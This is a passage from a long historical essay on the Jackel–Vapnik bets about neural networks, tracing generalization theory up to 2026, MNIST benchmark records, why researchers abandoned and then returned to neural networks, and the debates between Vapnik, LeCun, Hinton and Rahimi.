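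They are right about the number of weights, and their curves do follow the measured double descent. But they tested simple models, mostly on 800 images of the digits 5 and 8, with random features and a single trained layer. They also replaced the worst-case constants in Vapnik's theorem with smaller ones that they thought suited real data, which gives up the guarantee. Even so, with zero training error their formula is

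$$R\le\frac{3h}{N}\left(\ln\frac{N}{h}+1\right),$$

and for $N=800$ and $h=80$ it gives 99%. To guarantee an error below 10%, $h$ would have to be about 4. For networks with several trained layers, they acknowledge that the effect of training on the VC dimension is difficult or impossible to work out analytically. Their reply explains the shape of a curve in a simple case, and the bet was about big networks trained by backpropagation.

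### The theory in 2026

Generalization bounds have kept improving. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) gives bounds for trained networks themselves, rather than only for randomised or compressed substitutes. Language models are harder to bound because they have so many parameters. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) avoids this problem by bounding the performance of the prompt (the text that instructs the model) instead of the weights.

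*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bounds a model's prediction error by counting the tens of thousands of features active inside it instead of its weights. For GPT-2 Small, an old, small language model, the bound is 14.84 bits, compared with 15.62 for random guessing and a measured error of 7.37. With 32,000 calibration samples instead of 200,000, the bound is vacuous.

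The strongest recent theorem, by the standard of the bet, is from July 2026. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, study language models that practise on problems whose answers a program can check. If $C$ is the number of bits needed to write down how this training changed the weights, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

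$$\text{true accuracy}\ge\text{training accuracy}-\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\right)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln2+2\ln C+\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of training problems and $k$ the number of answers sampled for each. As an illustration, take 10,000 problems, a large $k$ and $\delta=0.05$. A change of 100 bits costs about 6 percentage points, while a change of a million bits makes the bound vacuous.

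Zhu and colleagues therefore trained one model freely and then taught a second to imitate it by adjusting very few numbers. The second model kept 84–97% of the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning, and the bounds were tight enough to be informative, coming within 6–11% of its measured accuracy in mathematics, programming and two other areas. But the theorem takes the original model, with its billions of weights, as given. It doesn't explain why that model is so good that a tiny adjustment is enough, which is what Jackel and Vapnik were betting about.

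Some theorists no longer think bounds are the right goal. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, published in April, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) propose a "learning mechanics" modelled on physics, which would accurately predict average behaviour instead of giving worst-case guarantees. They cite solvable simple cases, the limit of very wide networks, and empirical laws that relate performance to scale. They admit that "our understanding remains primitive" and that theory plays little part in everyday practice.

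The paper revived an argument over whether deep learning theory had failed. Sceptics replied that work on very wide networks does not solve the problem raised by random labels, but they granted that it had one clear practical success, a method for carrying training settings over from small networks to large ones. *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics* raises a deeper doubt about whether a full theory of deep learning exists at all. If learning mechanics succeeds, it may well be a better explanation than the one Jackel bet on, though Vapnik could still object that it contains no bounds. Interpretability researchers instead try to understand what particular parts of a trained network do, and Simon and colleagues compare this work to biology.

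A common informal answer is that training finds a simple network among those that fit the data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, August 2026) argues that this explanation has a gap. In Vapnik's theory, a theorem connects the simplicity of a family of classifiers to the error on new cases. The newer accounts call an individual classifier simple, for instance because its weights are small, but have no theorem linking that property to generalisation. Such a link would have to depend on the data, since a preference for smooth solutions helps only if the right answers also vary smoothly. Simon and colleagues write that no one has yet found a simple way to characterise real data, which makes it hard even to state the conditions that Jackel needed.

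## The 2005 deadline: out of favour but still in use

Vapnik lost the bet on use because he had bet that nobody would be using neural networks by 2005, and some engineers and researchers never stopped. He had still judged the mood of his field well. By then most machine-learning researchers had left neural networks for kernel methods, and even LeCun, who had witnessed the bets, gave networks up for about six years.

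### The cheque reader and other uses

The department's biggest success was a system that read the amounts on bank cheques. Banks considered such a system worth buying once it could read half the cheques with under 1% errors and leave the rest to clerks. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, 1998) describes how the department's system worked. The system first looked for places where the amount might be, then cut the writing there into pieces of ink. A piece could be a whole digit or part of one, so the system kept many possible groupings of the pieces. LeNet 5 scored each group as one of 95 characters or as rubbish, and the system chose the best-scoring sequence that formed a valid amount.

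The new system read 82% of 646 printed business cheques correctly, got 1% wrong and rejected 17%. The previous system had read 68% correctly with the same share of errors. NCR, then an AT&T subsidiary, built the new system into its machines, and US banks began using it in June 1996, fifteen months after the bets. In 1998 LeCun said it was reading millions of cheques a day.

Hinton mentioned in his lecture that backpropagation was also used to detect credit-card fraud, and by psychologists to build models of the mind. *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (2003), by Simard, Steinkraus and Platt at Microsoft, recommended convolutional networks for faxes, scanned documents and handwriting on tablet computers. Patrice Simard had worked in Jackel's department, and John Platt was known for a fast way of training SVMs.

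### Out of favour at the conferences

Simard and his co-authors supported neural networks at a time when the method was unfashionable. They recalled that in 2000 the organisers of Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS), a leading machine-learning conference, had found that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted, while papers on SVMs were more likely to be.

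LeCun told Mitchell that neural networks had become a "topic of mockery". He, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio renamed the subject "deep learning", partly to escape the old name. When NIPS turned down their workshop in 2007, they held it anyway with Canadian research money, and hundreds of people came. In *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI*, Bengio and LeCun (2007) argued that the field needed methods that could learn much more complex functions.

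LeCun's own break from neural networks had a lot to do with company politics. AT&T split up in 1996, separating him from the engineers who had turned his work into a cheque reader. NCR got the patents on convolutional networks, although LeCun says nobody there knew what those were. He took over Jackel's group, ended its work on neural networks, and spent about five years on compressing scanned documents for the internet. LeCun, the witness to the bets, didn't return to networks until 2002, after the deadline for the bet on understanding had passed.

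### Did SVMs ever beat convolutional networks on the digits?

In the 2014 Q&A that FastML excerpted, LeCun claimed that convolutional networks "were always the record holder on MNIST" and that SVMs had never really beaten them. According to the published error rates, this was not true in 2002.

| Year | Method | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Committee of three LeNet 4 networks | 0.7% |
| 1998 | SVM with shifted copies of its support vectors | 0.8% |
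| 2002 | Improved version of that SVM | 0.56% |
| 2003 | Convolutional network with warped digits | 0.4% |
| By 2006 | SVM with special preprocessing (Hitachi) | 0.42% |
| 2006 | Convolutional network with pre-trained layers | 0.39% |
| 2010 | Large fully connected network | 0.35% |
| 2012 | Committee of 35 convolutional networks | 0.23% |

*The MNIST Database*, a list of results that LeCun, Cortes and Burges published on LeCun's own website, includes DeCoste and Schölkopf's 2002 result. They straightened slanting digits, trained an SVM, made shifted copies of its support vectors, and trained a second SVM on those. The second SVM misread 56 of the 10,000 test digits, 14 fewer than the best earlier convolutional networks.

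Simard and colleagues took the record back the next year. They warped each digit by displacing every pixel at random and smoothing the displacements so that neighbouring pixels moved together, roughly as if the writer's hand had wobbled. Warping cut the error of a plain fully connected network from 1.6% to 0.7%. Their convolutional network had an error of 0.6% with simpler distortions, about level with the SVM, and 0.4% with warping.

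Keysers (2007), in *Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition*, compared the digits that the two systems misread. The network's lead over the 2002 SVM was again 14 digits. He drew many random samples from the test set and estimated a 96% probability that the network was really better. But he thought the type of classifier mattered less than how it dealt with variation in handwriting. The network's small advantage was that it could be trained on newly warped digits in every pass, about a thousand versions of each original. Keysers also listed the Hitachi SVM, which tied with the network.

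All these researchers used the same 10,000 test digits, so they could have accidentally tuned their methods to those digits. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou checked for this with 50,000 test digits that the department had never released. The error rates changed slightly, but the ranking of methods broadly held.

At the 2005 deadline, convolutional networks were slightly ahead of SVMs or level with them on the well-known digit benchmark, so a researcher who preferred SVMs gave up very little accuracy there. LeCun said the gap was much larger on harder images, such as faces, if the SVM had a general-purpose kernel and no hand-made features.

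### Why researchers gave up on networks

Hinton blamed practical limits. In his lecture he said that computers had been thousands of times too slow and labelled datasets hundreds of times too small, and that deep networks had started with weights that were too small. The last problem comes from the way backpropagation passes slopes down from layer to layer. With $n$ units per layer, random starting weights of typical size $s$, and units of slope $g$, each layer multiplies the slopes by roughly

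$$s\,\sqrt{n}\,g.$$

If this factor is one half, the slopes shrink 256-fold over eight layers, and the lowest layers hardly learn.

LeCun thought networks already worked very well and that people dropped them because they preferred methods with easier theory. SVMs also had a good practical case, as Hinton granted. They worked well, took less expertise and gave repeatable results. Simard and colleagues wrote that people thought network training required "arcane black magic", and that engineers avoided convolutional networks because they were hard to program. LeCun and Bottou had even needed to write an interpreter for the language that controlled their simulator.

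The best test of Hinton's explanation came two years before the 2012 ImageNet result. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues trained fully connected networks with up to 12 million weights on warped digits. They used plain backpropagation and the smooth units of the 1990s, without layer-by-layer pre-training. Hinton, Osindero and Teh had used pre-training to reach a 1.25% error rate on undistorted digits, against 1.4% for an SVM, according to *A Preliminary Review of Influential Works in Data-Driven Discovery* (2015).

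The best network had an error of 0.35%, a record at the time. It trained for about 115 hours on a graphics card, which ran backpropagation 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor. An ordinary processor of 2010 would have needed about six months. Processors of the late 1990s were at least 20 times slower than that, so they would have needed roughly ten years, which was the full term of Vapnik's bet.

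This strongly supports Hinton on computing speed and also fits what he said about weights. Cireşan and colleagues drew theirs at random between −0.05 and 0.05, so for their network with nine layers of 1,000 units the factor above is about 1, and the slopes do not vanish. Their result is weaker evidence about data, because the 60,000 labelled digits had existed since the mid-1990s and LeCun had already trained on distorted copies at that time.

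For photographs, data mattered more. LeCun said in 2014 that convolutional networks had been "OK but not great" on most of the older photo collections because the training sets were so small. ImageNet was much larger, with over a million labelled photographs. In its 2012 contest, a convolutional network with 60 million parameters, built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, had an error rate of 15.3%. The runner-up had 26.2%, as *A Preliminary Review of Influential Works in Data-Driven Discovery* records. The result shows that networks had not been hopeless, but it can't show how much each improvement contributed, because the winners had more data, faster hardware and better units all at once.

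The evidence on LeCun's explanation is mixed. In 2011 he submitted a paper to a leading computer-vision conference on labelling every pixel of a photograph. By his account, his network matched or beat the best results and ran fifty times as fast as its nearest rival. All three reviewers were very negative, and one asked why anyone would learn features that a person could design. The reviews certainly show prejudice, but not a preference for theory. No theory of large networks arrived in 2012, yet LeCun told Mitchell that the same conference went from being closed to neural networks that year to accepting almost nothing else by 2014.

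Researchers seem to have let theory and convenience decide between methods that performed about equally well, as on the digits, and stopped doing so when the gap reached 11 percentage points. If missing theory had been the main obstacle, a better error rate should not have removed it so quickly. On this reading, Hinton's explanation would explain why the gap had stayed small, and LeCun's would explain why researchers preferred SVMs while it did. The 2012 result doesn't refute the practical case for SVMs on small problems, where reliable results with little effort are valuable.

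### Does any reading of the bet save Vapnik?

Vapnik could argue that the networks that eventually succeeded were not the ones he had bet against, because some of their parts were new.

| Part | Bell Labs networks, 1995 | ImageNet winner, 2012 | Large language models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers of units with learned weights | yes | yes | yes |
| Training by backpropagation | yes | yes | yes |
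| Same weights applied at every position | in convolutional networks | in convolutional layers | yes |
| Units that pass positive inputs through unchanged | no | yes | some, or smooth variants |
| Rescaling of values between layers | no | yes | yes |
| Attention | no | no | yes |
| Main training task | labelled images | labelled images | predicting the next piece of text |
| Adjustable weights | up to about 123,000 | 60 million | billions or more |

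Attention, which dates from the 2010s, lets a network work out from the text how much each word should influence the others. It is the best reason to call today's models a different kind of network. The 2012 network is much closer to LeNet 5, and the one that Cireşan and colleagues trained in 2010 differed from 1990s networks in almost nothing but size.

The objection fails because none of these networks existed by the 2005 deadline, when LeCun was still training a close relative of LeNet 5. Networks like LeCun's were big by the standards of 1995, though Vapnik might disagree, and the fully connected network that Simard and colleagues trained in 2003 had over 600,000 weights. Researchers at Microsoft used such networks too, so Vapnik can't say that only stubborn academics did.

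If Vapnik had bet that neural networks would be out of favour with machine-learning researchers in 2005, he would have won easily.

### Brute force, invariants and alchemy

In 2014 Vapnik joined LeCun's laboratory at Facebook, but he remained sceptical of deep learning. At a conference in Berlin the next year, he said that ideas come from God or from the devil, and that in his own career the devil had always appeared as brute force. KDnuggets' *Does Deep Learning Come from the Devil?* (2015) reports that he acknowledged how well deep learning performed but thought that it and big data had a flavour of brute force. He compared the study of learning to building a Stradivarius, and practical engineering to playing one, which a violinist can do beautifully without knowing why the instrument sounds as it does.

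Vapnik's best argument was that a baby learns without billions of labelled examples, so a method that needs them may be missing something basic about learning. In 2018, in the *Vladimir Vapnik* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he proposed testing whether a method could match deep learning's accuracy of about 99.5% on the MNIST digits with a hundredth of the 60,000 training examples.

He hoped to get there with what he called statistical invariants. NYU Tandon's *Prestigious AI Series Wraps up with Lecture* (2018) describes them as a way to combine data with the knowledge of a teacher. The teacher chooses a property $\psi$ that one can measure in any image, such as how symmetrical it is. Suppose the task is to recognise 3s, $y_i$ is 1 for a 3 and 0 for anything else, and $f(x_i)$ is the classifier's estimate of the probability that image $x_i$ is a 3. The classifier must then satisfy

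$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\psi(x_i)\,f(x_i)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\psi(x_i)\,y_i.$$

The images the classifier labels as 3s must have as much symmetry in total as the real 3s. Each such condition rules out many classifiers, and by Vapnik's theory a smaller, less varied family needs fewer examples. The property has to be useful. Vapnik illustrated this with the saying about things that swim and quack like a duck. Asking whether something plays chess like a duck, he explained, wouldn't help.

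The hard part is finding good properties. Vapnik said he knew nothing about how a good teacher does this, and called it the real problem of intelligence. LeCun's side had also been building knowledge into networks for decades. At Bell Labs, Simard had devised tangent prop, which trains a network so that slightly rotating or shifting a digit hardly changes the output. It helped fully connected networks a lot but convolutional networks only a little, since their wiring already contained some of this knowledge.

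Vapnik also had a mathematical argument that depth is unnecessary. The representer theorem shows that, for a given kernel $K$ and a suitable penalty on complexity, the best solution has the form

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_i\,K(x_i,x),$$

which is a shallow network with one unit per training example. This is LeCun's "glorified template matching", with the training examples as the templates and the $a_i$ as their weights. The theorem is correct, but someone has to choose the kernel first. It doesn't show that a fixed kernel is as good as features learned from the data, which was the point in dispute. Vapnik was also hard to move with results. When Fridman brought up AlphaGo, the neural-network program that beat the best human player at Go, he replied that Go must not be a very difficult problem.

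LeCun had the other half of this argument with Ali Rahimi, who received an award at NIPS in 2017 for earlier work on kernel methods. In his acceptance talk, Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy because people used many methods they didn't understand. The concern is serious because someone who doesn't know why a method works can't say in advance when it will fail, and tests on held-back examples only help if future cases resemble them.

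LeCun answered in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He agreed that understanding was good but called the comparison insulting and wrong. He argued that inventions usually come before their theory, as telescopes came before the theory of optics and steam engines before thermodynamics. In his view, theorists prefer simple problems and take on a complex one only when it has become important in practice. He compared choosing methods for their theory to looking for lost keys under a street light when you know you dropped them elsewhere. He thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous because it had already led the field to abandon neural networks for over ten years.

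LeCun was right that a missing theory is a poor reason to give up a method that works. But Rahimi was complaining about the lack of understanding, and one can want to understand a method better without giving it up. LeCun's examples even support Rahimi's point slightly, since thermodynamics later explained what limits the efficiency of any steam engine.

By 2026 LeCun had become more forgiving about the lost decade. He told Mitchell that nobody was to blame, and that research communities settle into a way of thinking and dismiss the evidence against it until that evidence becomes overwhelming. He thinks this is happening again, and that the orthodoxy is now large language models, which are a kind of neural network. He complained that they are "sucking the air out of the room".
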